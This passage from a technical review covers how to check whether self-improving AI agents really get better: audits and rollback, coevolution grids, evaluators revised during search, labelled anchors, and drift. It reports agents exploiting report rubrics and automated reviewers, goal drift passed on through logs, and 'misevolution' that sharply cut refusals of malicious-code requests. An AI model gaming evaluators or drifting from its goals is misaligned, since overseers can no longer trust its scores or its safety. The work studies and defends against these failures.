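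| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (10.0) | 17.6 (0.1) | 20.8 (0.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (2.3) | 1.6 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (9.5) | 19.9 (0.6) | 22.0 (0.0) |
| Average | 7.7 (6.9) | 13.9 (0.5) | 15.4 (0.4) |

About 80% of the average gain came with rollback on self-written tests, and the audit added only 1.5 points. Adding the losses back to the final scores gives average peaks of 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8. The agents therefore found similarly good programs in all three conditions, and rollback helped keep them.

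These results don't settle how much the external audit contributes. With rollback on self-written tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the larger experiment and 19.9 in this trial, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 6.8 and 16.4. These differences between experiments are much larger than the audit's 1.5-point lead. The trial also had no gate that rejected candidates at random, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from making fewer changes.

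MiniMax-M2.7 is the clearest case for an external check. Its own tests never rejected a candidate, so rollback was never triggered, while the sealed audit rejected eight. Guo and colleagues' results support the claim that some external check is a useful safeguard when self-written tests are too easy, but not their stronger conclusion that one is necessary.

The audit also did well in three other games, with a higher final score than no protection in 9 of 12 model-game comparisons, a lower score in one and the same score in two. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs stayed at −21 and the audit had no good program to protect.

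### Revealing the audit scores

In another version of the Breakout experiment, the agent saw the audit scores after a rejection. Average deployment truth was lower than with the sealed audit for five models and the same for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, but its runs with the sealed audit varied enormously. For Gemini-3-Flash, the difference was only 2 points. Guo and colleagues consider confidentiality an important part of the method. Their data are consistent with that but can't show how much harm disclosure does.

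The evidence is stronger that agents don't need to see the scores. When Park and Choi used actual sign-ups to accept or reject changes, the final website averaged 113.0 sign-ups if the agent saw the numbers and 110.0 if it saw only whether each change was accepted. With three runs per version, this difference is negligible. However, Park and Choi accepted changes using the same sign-up count that measured success, so the accepted website could never get worse by that measure. Guo and colleagues kept the audit separate from deployment truth, so they could see the audit fail.

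### When the audit is wrong

The audit failed in one longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but deployment truth fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The loop then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, so deployment truth stayed at 13.8. This prevented further losses but also kept the worse program in place.

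An external gate can also stop working without any visible error. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examined a judging model that was supposed to give lower scores to training sets dominated by a few tasks. In 9 of 37 configurations, its score was the same however unbalanced the set was. The paper recommends removing the property that a gate is meant to measure and checking whether the score changes. For a game audit, developers could submit a deliberately damaged program and see whether the loop rejects it.

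Rollback has limits too. Wang and Qi found that restoring a stored copy of an agent's prompt returned its behaviour to normal, within the variation between runs. When they discarded the copy and had a model write a change to undo the edit, the agent's results still differed from the original on about 16% of tasks beyond that variation. Developers therefore need to store every accepted version in full. Even then, rollback can't reverse what an agent did before anyone noticed the problem. While in use, accepted changes in Wang and Qi's tests altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

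## Telling progress from cycling when both sides evolve

A sealed audit stays the same, so it can show whether an agent has improved. A score is hard to interpret on its own when it depends on something that changes along with the agent, such as a rival program or a judge that learns.

A side's score against its current opponent can stay flat while both sides improve. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76%. If two equal players both gain 200 points, each still scores 50% against the other, although each would score about 76% against the other's former self. The score can also rise while neither side improves. Someone who switches from rock to paper against an opponent who always plays rock goes from drawing every game to winning every game, although paper is no better than rock overall.

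### The Red Queen hypothesis

Coevolution is evolution in which species adapt to one another. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used it to explain a pattern in the fossil record. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains, Van Valen found that in most groups of related species, the chance of extinction did not depend on how long a species had already existed. If N₀ species exist at the start, the number left after time t is

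N(t) = N₀e^(−λt),

where λ is a constant extinction rate. With λ = 0.1 per million years, half of the species are gone after ln 2 / 0.1, or 6.9 million years, whether they were new or ancient at the start. This is surprising if evolution makes species better at surviving.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. Prey that become faster soon face faster predators. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Biologists soon questioned whether extinction rates are constant. A rival model, the Court Jester, attributes most extinctions and new species to unpredictable physical changes, such as shifts in climate.

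The hypothesis doesn't rule out long-term progress. Miconi (2007) points out in *The Road to Everywhere* that Van Valen used "staying in the same place" to mean staying alive, not stagnating in ability. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than ancient predators were at catching ancient prey, but might massacre the ancient prey. They called this kind of cumulative improvement an arms race.

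### A cycle in which every version wins

Coevolution can also go in circles. Suppose an agent and its opponent play rock-paper-scissors, and each version of either player always makes the same move. The opponent starts with rock, so the agent adopts paper. The opponent then switches to scissors, the agent switches to rock, and so on. The table shows how each version of the agent does against each version of the opponent, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

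| Agent | 1: rock | 2: scissors | 3: paper | 4: rock | 5: scissors | 6: paper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paper | **1** | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 50% |
| 2: rock | ½ | **1** | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3: scissors | 0 | ½ | **1** | 0 | ½ | 1 | 50% |
| 4: paper | 1 | 0 | ½ | **1** | 0 | ½ | 50% |
| 5: rock | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | **1** | 0 | 50% |
| 6: scissors | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | **1** | 50% |

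The bold numbers are the results during the run. Each version beats the latest opponent, so the agent appears to succeed in every round. But no version does better than any other against the full set of opponents. A neutral shadow, the control that replaces selection with random choice, would not expose the problem, because each new version wins on merit.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found a similar cycle in simulated robots. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast but sensed only nearby objects. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. The predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, while the prey alternated between staying still and moving fast. Chasing beats staying still, moving fast beats chasing, waiting beats moving fast, and staying still beats waiting. In the best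 run, the prey discovered fast movement at generation 21, abandoned it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

### Ancestral-opponent grids and master tournaments

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to detect such cycles, called "Current Individual vs. Ancestral Opponents". Researchers save the best individual, or champion, of every generation on both sides. After the run, they play each champion against the opposing champions from its own and earlier generations. In a table with a row for each champion's generation and a column for each opponent's, each side's results fill the triangle on and below the diagonal. In Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament, each champion also plays later opponents, which fills the rest of the table.

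With the agent's versions in rows and the opponents in columns, both in order of age, researchers can read the grid as follows:

- Down a column, the opponent stays the same, so changes in the result come from the agent.
- In an ideal arms race, the agent wins below the diagonal, against older opponents, and loses above it, against newer ones.
- In a cycle, the same pattern of wins and losses keeps returning.
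- A win with a loss directly below it means that the new version has lost an ability its predecessor had.

In the robots' best run, predators won about as often above the diagonal as below it, so there was no sign of a sustained arms race.

A full grid for 500 generations requires 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, sampled every tenth generation, which cut the number to 2,500 and made long-term trends easier to see. Their creatures competed for control of a cube. In one run, a champion could beat every sampled opponent, including all the later ones, but evolution replaced it with a successor that did better against the current opponent. The successor then lost to a new strategy that the old champion would have beaten.

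### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi argues that "better" has no clear meaning until researchers specify a set of opponents. If player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats only A, few people would call Z the better player. He therefore distinguishes three kinds of progress, depending on which opponents researchers use to compare new versions with old ones.

| Progress | Opponents used for the comparison | Evidence needed |
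|---|---|---|
| Local | current ones | results of the old and new versions against the latest opponents |
| Historical | all those met so far | results of both versions against the saved opponents |
| Global | all possible ones | results of both versions against strong opponents from outside the run |

Natural selection directly produces only local progress. The rock-paper-scissors agent makes local progress in every round from the second onward, because its new move beats the current opponent and its old one does not. It makes no lasting historical progress, because all three moves do equally well over each full cycle.

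Nobody can test an agent against all possible opponents, so evidence of global progress always comes from a sample. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends testing against opponents from independent runs. Later opponents from the same run also provide some evidence, but they share a history with the opponents that shaped the agent. Opponents from outside the run must also be strong, because beating randomly generated ones is weak evidence of progress.

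Miconi and Channon showed that testing champions only against opponents from their own run can hide differences between them. In one run, several champions had perfect records against the sampled opponents from that run. When the researchers added champions from another run as opponents, two of those with perfect records beat nearly all of the 150 opponents, while others did much worse.

### What an archive of opponents fixes and misses

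Researchers can reduce cycling by keeping past champions in an archive and making new individuals compete against them. An individual that beats only the latest opponent then scores badly. When Nolfi and Floreano drew opponents at random from all earlier generations, the grid looked much more like that of an ideal arms race.

However, testing against an archive covers only strategies that the run has already found. Suppose there are ten possible opponents and the archive contains three. The old version beats two of the three in the archive and six of the other seven. The new version beats all three in the archive but only two of the other seven. It has made historical progress but is worse globally, because it beats five of the ten opponents where the old version beat eight.

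Miconi reports a proof by Sevan Ficici that this can happen whenever "better" means a higher average score, even if the archive never discards anything. Ficici also showed that it can't happen if the goal is a Nash equilibrium and the run keeps all its information. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose moves at random, each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

In the original set-up, robots evolved with an archive were slightly more general than those evolved without one. After Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera too, both methods produced lasting progress. The archive still gave the better-looking grid, but robots evolved with it tended to lose to robots evolved without it. One likely cause is that each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing archive, so the challenge changes less and less. Results varied a lot between runs, so this doesn't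 show that archives usually do harm.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that earlier competitive experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress. Their method, later called Generalist, trains individuals against some opponents and uses the rest to check whether the changes help more widely. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared it with three archive methods on another predator-and-prey task. Each method had ten runs and the same number of simulation steps. The researchers then tested the champions from all 40 runs against one another. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a predator scores more for a quicker catch.

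| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Archive that removes weak opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved consistently from phase to phase. This is good evidence for withholding some opponents from training, although it comes from one task, and the same four methods produced nearly all of the outside opponents.

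### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Because the memory doesn't separate instructions from data, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or its own.

Each run starts with one human-written warrior, and each round goes like this:

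1. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, repeatedly modifies stored warriors.
2. Each new warrior fights the champions of the last K rounds, all in the same memory.
3. The system keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how much memory a warrior uses and how many processes it starts.
4. The best warrior overall becomes the new champion.

Warriors earn points by surviving and earn more by eliminating others, because the surviving warriors share the available points equally at every moment. With two warriors and 2 points in total, one that destroys its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

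The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so optimising against one opponent had mostly produced specialists.

Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written warriors and tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors. The share that a champion beat or drew with, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. The search did not use results from these battles, and each run started with only one human-written warrior, so familiarity with the test opponents can't explain much of the rise. One champion, which they present as a strong example, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and drew with another 4.4%.

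Generality rose for every value of K, including K = 1, where each champion had to beat only its predecessor. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77%. Since the K = 1 runs improved despite having many more cycles, finding a cycle does not rule out global progress.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing opponents. Later rounds start from earlier champions, so their warriors come from more search. A control with the same total search against one fixed opponent would show how much of the rise comes from longer search, but Kumar and colleagues do not report one.

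Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, although their code remained just as varied. Within each run, this pattern of results changed more and more slowly, partly because each new champion mattered less as the number of opponents grew. The experiment is good evidence of global progress but no evidence that the warriors would keep developing new strategies indefinitely.

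### When the opponent is an evaluator

The same method works when an agent's evaluator changes, as it does in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Developers save every version of the agent and every evaluator, then score old and new versions under old and new evaluators. Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | **60%** | 50% | 40% |
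| Version 2 | 70% | **60%** | 50% |
| Version 3 | 80% | 70% | **60%** |

During the run, developers would see only the scores in bold, which stay at 60%. The columns show that the agent gained 20 points under each evaluator, and the rows show that the evaluators became 20 points stricter. If every version had instead scored 60%, 70% and 80% under the three evaluators, the visible score would have risen by 20 points even though the agent had not improved.

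Developers need to fill in the whole grid because evaluators may rank the same versions differently. If version 3 beats version 1 under evaluator 3 but loses to it under evaluator 1, the standards have changed, which a comparison under only one evaluator would not show. For long runs, developers can sample every tenth version and evaluator, as Miconi and Channon did with generations. They also have to save the judging model and its settings, since the same rubric can produce different scores with another model.

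The comparison with games is limited because an evaluator can wrongly give a low score, whereas a warrior that crashes has lost, whoever its opponent was. The self-written test suites in BOBA, for instance, often rejected correct programs. An agent that improves under every saved evaluator has therefore made historical progress, but by standards that may all be mistaken.

Evidence of global progress has to come from evaluators outside the run. Evaluators from independent runs can expose standards specific to one run, but they may share errors if they use the same underlying model. To find those errors, developers need to check the evaluators against work whose quality they have established another way, such as programs people have tested in actual use.

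## Evaluators that are revised during the search

A fixed evaluator stops being useful once every candidate passes, because its scores no longer show which version is better. Several systems from 2026 therefore replace the evaluator during the search. Developers then have to check the evaluators against something that doesn't change. Most use an anchor, a fixed set of examples with labels from outside the system.

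### Epochs in the Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that improves agents and evaluators together. They published the paper in June and revised it in October. Each version in the archive is a folder of code containing agents (such as a writer of research papers), evaluators (such as a reviewer of those papers) and an improver that can edit everything in the folder. The search runs in epochs:

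1. Freeze. The current evaluator stays the same for the whole epoch.
2. Search. The improver creates new versions and the frozen evaluator scores their work. The system chooses parents by estimated clade metaproductivity, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
3. Challenge. At the next checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with others from the archive by their accuracy on the anchor.
4. Replace. The evaluator with the highest cautious score takes over. The current one wins ties.
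5. Erase. After a replacement, the system deletes every record that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the rankings. Results from ordinary tests and from the anchor remain.

For reviewers, the anchor contains 50 papers that conferences accepted and 50 that they rejected. For graders of mathematical proofs, it contains 100 proofs with human grades.

The cautious score accounts for how many examples an evaluator has judged. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, the score is the value that a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution exceeds with 95% probability. An evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 scores about 73%, and one with 9 out of 10 scores about 64%, so the evaluator with the longer record ranks higher.

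The replacement rule in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) compares two lower limits without testing the difference between them, so a challenger with 81 right answers out of 100 would replace an evaluator with 80. This is a weaker rule than Iacob and colleagues describe when they write that a challenger takes over only when they are fairly sure it is better. Many challengers also compete on the same anchor, so part of a winner's lead may be luck.

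The anchor also limits how long evaluators can keep improving. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every evaluator judges all N examples, the evaluator can be replaced at most N times, because each new one must get at least one more example right than the last.

### Why the system erases old scores

Suppose a lenient evaluator accepted 32 of version A's 40 papers. A stricter evaluator then replaces it and accepts 10 of A's next 20 papers and 12 of 20 papers by a new version, B. If the system keeps the old records, A has 42 acceptances out of 60 (70%) and ranks above B (60%). If it discards them, A has 50% and ranks below B, which is the correct order under the new standard.

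In a control run without erasure, the rankings before and after each evaluator replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so new evaluators had little influence on the search.

Erasure adds a lot of work because the system has to evaluate old versions again. Placing the checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on limits this work. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the system repeats at most 16,383 evaluations. With a checkpoint after every 100 evaluations, the limit would be about 750,000.

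### Comparing scores from different epochs

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, scores typically drop after the evaluator is replaced and then recover. Neither the drop nor the recovery shows whether the agents have improved since the previous epoch, because a different evaluator is scoring them. The mathematical guarantees apply only within an epoch.

Developers can use the anchor to compare evaluators from different epochs because its examples and labels never change. To compare agents, they also need a fixed test or panel of judges that scores saved versions from every epoch, much like an ancestral-opponent grid.

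One experiment shows that internal scores can be misleading, because the less accurate reviewer produced the higher acceptance rate. By the end, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, while the revised reviewer in the full system accepted about 90% of its writer's papers. But the fixed reviewer judged only 78% of the anchor papers correctly, compared with about 95% for the revised reviewer.

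Measurement conditions have to stay the same too. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), ten rounds of changes to a scaffold appeared to raise its score on a fixed test from 0.330 to 0.386, but the researchers had measured the two scores on different days and machines. When they ran both versions on one machine on the same night, the gain was 0.019 on the development tasks and 0.012 on held-out tasks, which is within the noise. In another run, a bug had prevented three accepted edits from ever running.

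### Coding results

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. Iacob and colleagues used 28 for feedback, 57 for selection and 28 as a held-out test. Their baseline combines the editable improver from Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, and uses a fixed evaluator. All the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which can run at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
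|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold, average of four attempts | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 75.0% (21 of 28) | 78.6% (22) | 82.1% (23) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 85.7% (24) | 85.7% (24) |

At low effort, the Red Queen coder scored 82.1% and the baseline scored 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. If the two results are independent, the difference of 7.1 points has a standard error of about 11 points. Even if the Red Queen coder solved every task that the baseline solved plus two more, the standard error would be about 5 points. The lead at the other effort levels adds little evidence, because it comes from the same two coders on the same tasks. The comparison also includes only one search per method, and the Red Queen search used 37% more tokens before it produced its best coder.

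On the coding benchmark Polyglot, the system passed 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and the baseline passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

It is also doubtful that better reviews produced the better DeepSWE coder. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but only three replacements came before the search created the winning coder. Excluding the initial reviewer, the six reviewers before the final one together accepted 93% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests and 89% of those that failed. Their verdicts were therefore almost useless for telling whether a patch worked, even though most of these reviewers had replaced their predecessors by scoring higher on the anchor.

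The final reviewer was better at telling good patches from bad ones but very strict, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. It came too late to help create the winning coder, though it may have influenced which coder the system selected at the end.

Working on the reviewer may also have helped through edits that affected both agents. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared code or both roles. One early edit, for instance, gave the reviewer a way to look up files and the coder a checklist of requirements. This benefit would come from improving two related agents together, and it might not require replacing the evaluator.

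### Paper writing

In the paper-writing experiment, each writer produced 100 papers from titles and abstracts, and a panel of four automated reviewers judged them. The table shows the share of papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Hyperagents' reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
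| Fixed-evaluator baseline's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average of all four | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without its own reviewer | 25.7% | 42.0% | 43.7% |

The other three reviewers also accepted more of the writer's papers, so its advantage doesn't depend on its own reviewer. This is good evidence that the search found something that satisfies several automated reviewers.

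The result is much weaker evidence that the papers are better. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so they may share errors that the writer learned to exploit. No human expert judged the papers. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's work ranged from 5% to 86%. The changes that led to the best writer included a longer word target and a fix that recovered papers lost to formatting errors, neither of which makes the research better.

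### The reviewer that favoured machine-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64 to 86% of machine-written ones. It was also the most accurate reviewer on held-out human papers, at 88%. High accuracy on human work therefore doesn't show how an evaluator will treat agents' work.

To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

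Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is a reviewer's accuracy on human papers that conferences accepted, p₋ is its accuracy on those they rejected, and r is the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5. One that is right about 80% of both kinds of human paper and rejects 70% of the machine-written ones scores 0.775.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29 to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced. These figures imply that it accepted about 31 of the 50 papers that conferences had accepted and 1 of the 50 they had rejected, so the corrected reviewer turned down many good human papers.

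Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had independently labelled the machine-written ones. Expert labels for a sample of them would test whether the correction removed a bias or introduced one.

### Proof writing

Three automated graders scored proofs for 20 Olympiad problems on a scale of 0 to 7. The static prover in the table is a human-designed pipeline with no evolutionary search.

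| Prover | All three graders | Without the Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Red Queen, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 |

The Red Queen prover's lead over the static one depends on its own grader, which gave it an average of about 4.9. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen prover's proofs, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the static prover's solutions. The Red Queen grader may have correctly scored good proofs that the others marked too low, but the prover may also have learned to satisfy that grader's standards. Human grades for these proofs would settle the question.

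The reported standard error of about 0.4 marks assumes that the three grades of each proof are independent. Counting each proof once would raise it to about 0.7, so the remaining lead over the fixed-evaluator search is uncertain too.

A separate experiment compared the full system with a version in which the grader's code could also improve, but the evaluator used in the search stayed fixed. The full system's best grader agreed with human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the fixed-evaluator version, and its best prover scored 3.60, compared with 3.05. The intervals overlap heavily in both comparisons, so the results suggest that revising the evaluator helps but don't establish it.

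### Double Ratchet and small anchors

Labelling examples takes work, so it matters how many an anchor needs. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes Double Ratchet, which improves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of defect. Double Ratchet trains the metric to agree with just ten labelled examples, and also uses agreement across unlabelled outputs as a guide. It checks the result against a separate anchor held out from training.

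On held-out tasks in programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved 88 to 110% of the gain that the same procedure achieved using correct answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. For example, if correct answers would raise a score from 50% to 60%, 88% of that gain would raise it to 58.8%.

Ten examples alone could not support this result. If each example has a yes-or-no label, a metric that assigns labels at random has about a 0.1% chance of matching all ten. But in a search through 1,000 such metrics, the chance that at least one matches all ten is about 62%. The held-out anchor and the unlabelled outputs are therefore important safeguards. When the researchers removed the anchor's protections, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

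Even with the anchor, the agent's skills exploited the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and the researchers fixed it by adding one detector. A judge that was given the task then preferred the new reports to those from before the search in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. The episode is good evidence for keeping an independent judge alongside the anchor, because a small anchor can't include every exploit an agent might find.

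### What later systems keep outside the loop

Three systems from autumn 2026 need fewer labels. They differ in what they keep fixed and how much a bad evaluator can affect before anything stops it.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal et al., 2026) alternates between revising a grader and revising the solver whose work it scores. Changing only one at a time makes it easier to see what caused a change in the score. The revisions don't use correct answers. A labelled validation set is used only to choose the best saved versions and decide when to stop. The labels therefore can't prevent a bad grader from misdirecting the next solver update, but the system can use them to return an earlier version. Gao and colleagues report similar performance with a fixed number of rounds and no validation set, which suggests that the labels weren't essential on their benchmarks.

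In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe UCoE, a system that takes a good response and damages one property, for instance by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. The original should then be better on that property, which gives the pair its label. A new evaluator must do well on these pairs before it replaces the current one.

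UCoE ranks evaluators by their worst result across the kinds of damage. Suppose one evaluator picks the original in 95%, 95% and 55% of pairs for three kinds of damage, and another picks it in 75% for each. The first has the higher average, but UCoE ranks the second higher because its worst result is 75% rather than 55%. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the kinds tested, and real responses may contain other errors.

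With the model Qwen3-8B, judges preferred UCoE's responses to direct answers 59.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to repairing the current response, so this result provides little evidence about the value of revising the evaluator.

Verify by Doing uses no labelled examples. A fixed reviewing model compares the old and new checkers' reports on the same work, and the new checker replaces the old one only if the model prefers its report regardless of which it reads first. Before keeping a change to the agent, Lin and colleagues also require evidence from the changed agent's fresh output. On the office-workflow tasks, the pass rate was 35.4% with an unrevised checker and 37.0% with a revised one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A similar difference on banking tasks, 47.1% unrevised and 49.5% revised, makes a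 small benefit more plausible.

| System | What can change | What stays outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | agents, evaluators and improver | labelled anchor and replacement rule |
| Double Ratchet | skills and metric | ten-example anchor, held-out anchor and independent judge |
| DUET | instructions and skills of solver and grader | update procedure and, by default, a labelled validation set |
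| UCoE | evaluator program and the agent's memory | pairs with known preferences and replacement rule |
| Verify by Doing | procedures for doing and checking one task | requirements, reviewing model and acceptance rules |

Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine that used ordinary task observations in place of its labelled anchor. This version passed 33.7% of the office tasks, compared with 37.0% for Verify by Doing. The result shows that active checking can work better when there are no labels, but it doesn't test the original system, which relies on labels.

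*DecoEvo* adds another kind of separation by revising its rubric generator without using the solver's total score. This prevents a rubric from being favored just because it gives the solver a higher score.

### Anchors where experts disagree

An anchor is easier to defend when its labels come from tests that a program passes or fails than when they come from judgments about which research idea deserves funding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced AI safety researchers on 92 pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they gave with strong confidence. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers match the labels only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and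 60%, so this is weak evidence that even the best model can judge such proposals.

Disagreement among experts reduces what an anchor can detect. Suppose an evaluator is right with probability e, a label is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ea + (1 − e)(1 − a).

For two evaluators with accuracies e₁ and e₂, the measured difference is therefore (2a − 1)(e₁ − e₂). If labels are no better than guesses, a is 0.5 and the measured difference is zero.

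As a rough guide, suppose that an expert and a label are equally reliable, each correct with probability a, and agree 77% of the time. Then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77, so a is about 0.87. A perfect evaluator would match only 87% of the labels, and a real 10-point improvement would appear as 7.3 points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 370 examples instead of 200, if the two evaluators' results are independent. An anchor the size of TASTE could expose a very bad evaluator, but it could not support a series of small evaluator replacements.

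More examples reduce random errors but not a preference the experts share. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If every expert judged too quickly, a larger set of their opinions would contain the same mistakes.

Records of past decisions can provide many more labels. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained models on journals' publication decisions. These models judged management research pitches better than general-purpose models, which barely exceeded chance. But an evaluator that matches these decisions has learned what journals publish, including any preference for fashionable topics. To find out whether an agent's research ideas are getting better, developers would also have to carry out some of them, including ones the evaluator rejected, and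 compare the results.

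## Drift in behaviour and in the world the agent works in

An anchor can show whether an evaluator has become less accurate, but not whether the agent has changed in ways that no evaluator measures or whether its environment has changed. Researchers use "drift" for several of these changes, which have different causes and need different tests.

### Four kinds of drift

- Neutral changes accumulate because nothing selects against them. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent's library of written instructions that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words. Some rules were repairs for particular spreadsheet cells, such as P6 and Q6. A rule like that does nothing on most other spreadsheets, so no drop in the score leads to its removal.
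- The agent loses abilities that the score does not test. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, gave an agent a skill library of limited size and moved it from algebra to geometry and then to number theory. New skills pushed out old ones, and the agent's algebra scores fell.
- Goals or standards move. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to the goal of maximising profit in a stock-trading simulation, even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. A self-modifying agent that stores its old logs could pass drift on to later versions in the same way.
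- The agent's own deployment changes its setting. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, tested updates to a player of Leduc, a simplified form of poker. Among updates that had looked like improvements, 2.5% turned out to be harmful when opponents had one step to respond. After eight steps of adaptation, the figure was 51.7%.

A changed setting is not drift in the agent itself, but it also breaks the link between the score and real performance.

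### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. They looked for unintended and harmful results of this process, which they call "misevolution", in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the procedure for calling the model and combining its answers).

The clearest declines came from the memory and workflow experiments. In both, researchers asked a coding agent for malicious programs before and after it had evolved on ordinary coding tasks.

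| What evolved | Response to harmful requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory experiment changed no weights. The agent only summarised strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and kept the summaries in its context. Refusals fell by 45 points but harmful code rose by only 20, so about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor working harmful code. A control with equally long but unrelated text would show whether the strategies themselves caused the drop in refusals. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references raised refusals to 66.9%, which suggests that it had been relying on them too much.

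The evolved workflow, which looked harmless, produced three solutions and selected one. It sometimes selected a more detailed solution, which can be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

Every model that trained on data it had generated also became less safe. In one 200-step training run, the decline was gradual. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own data.

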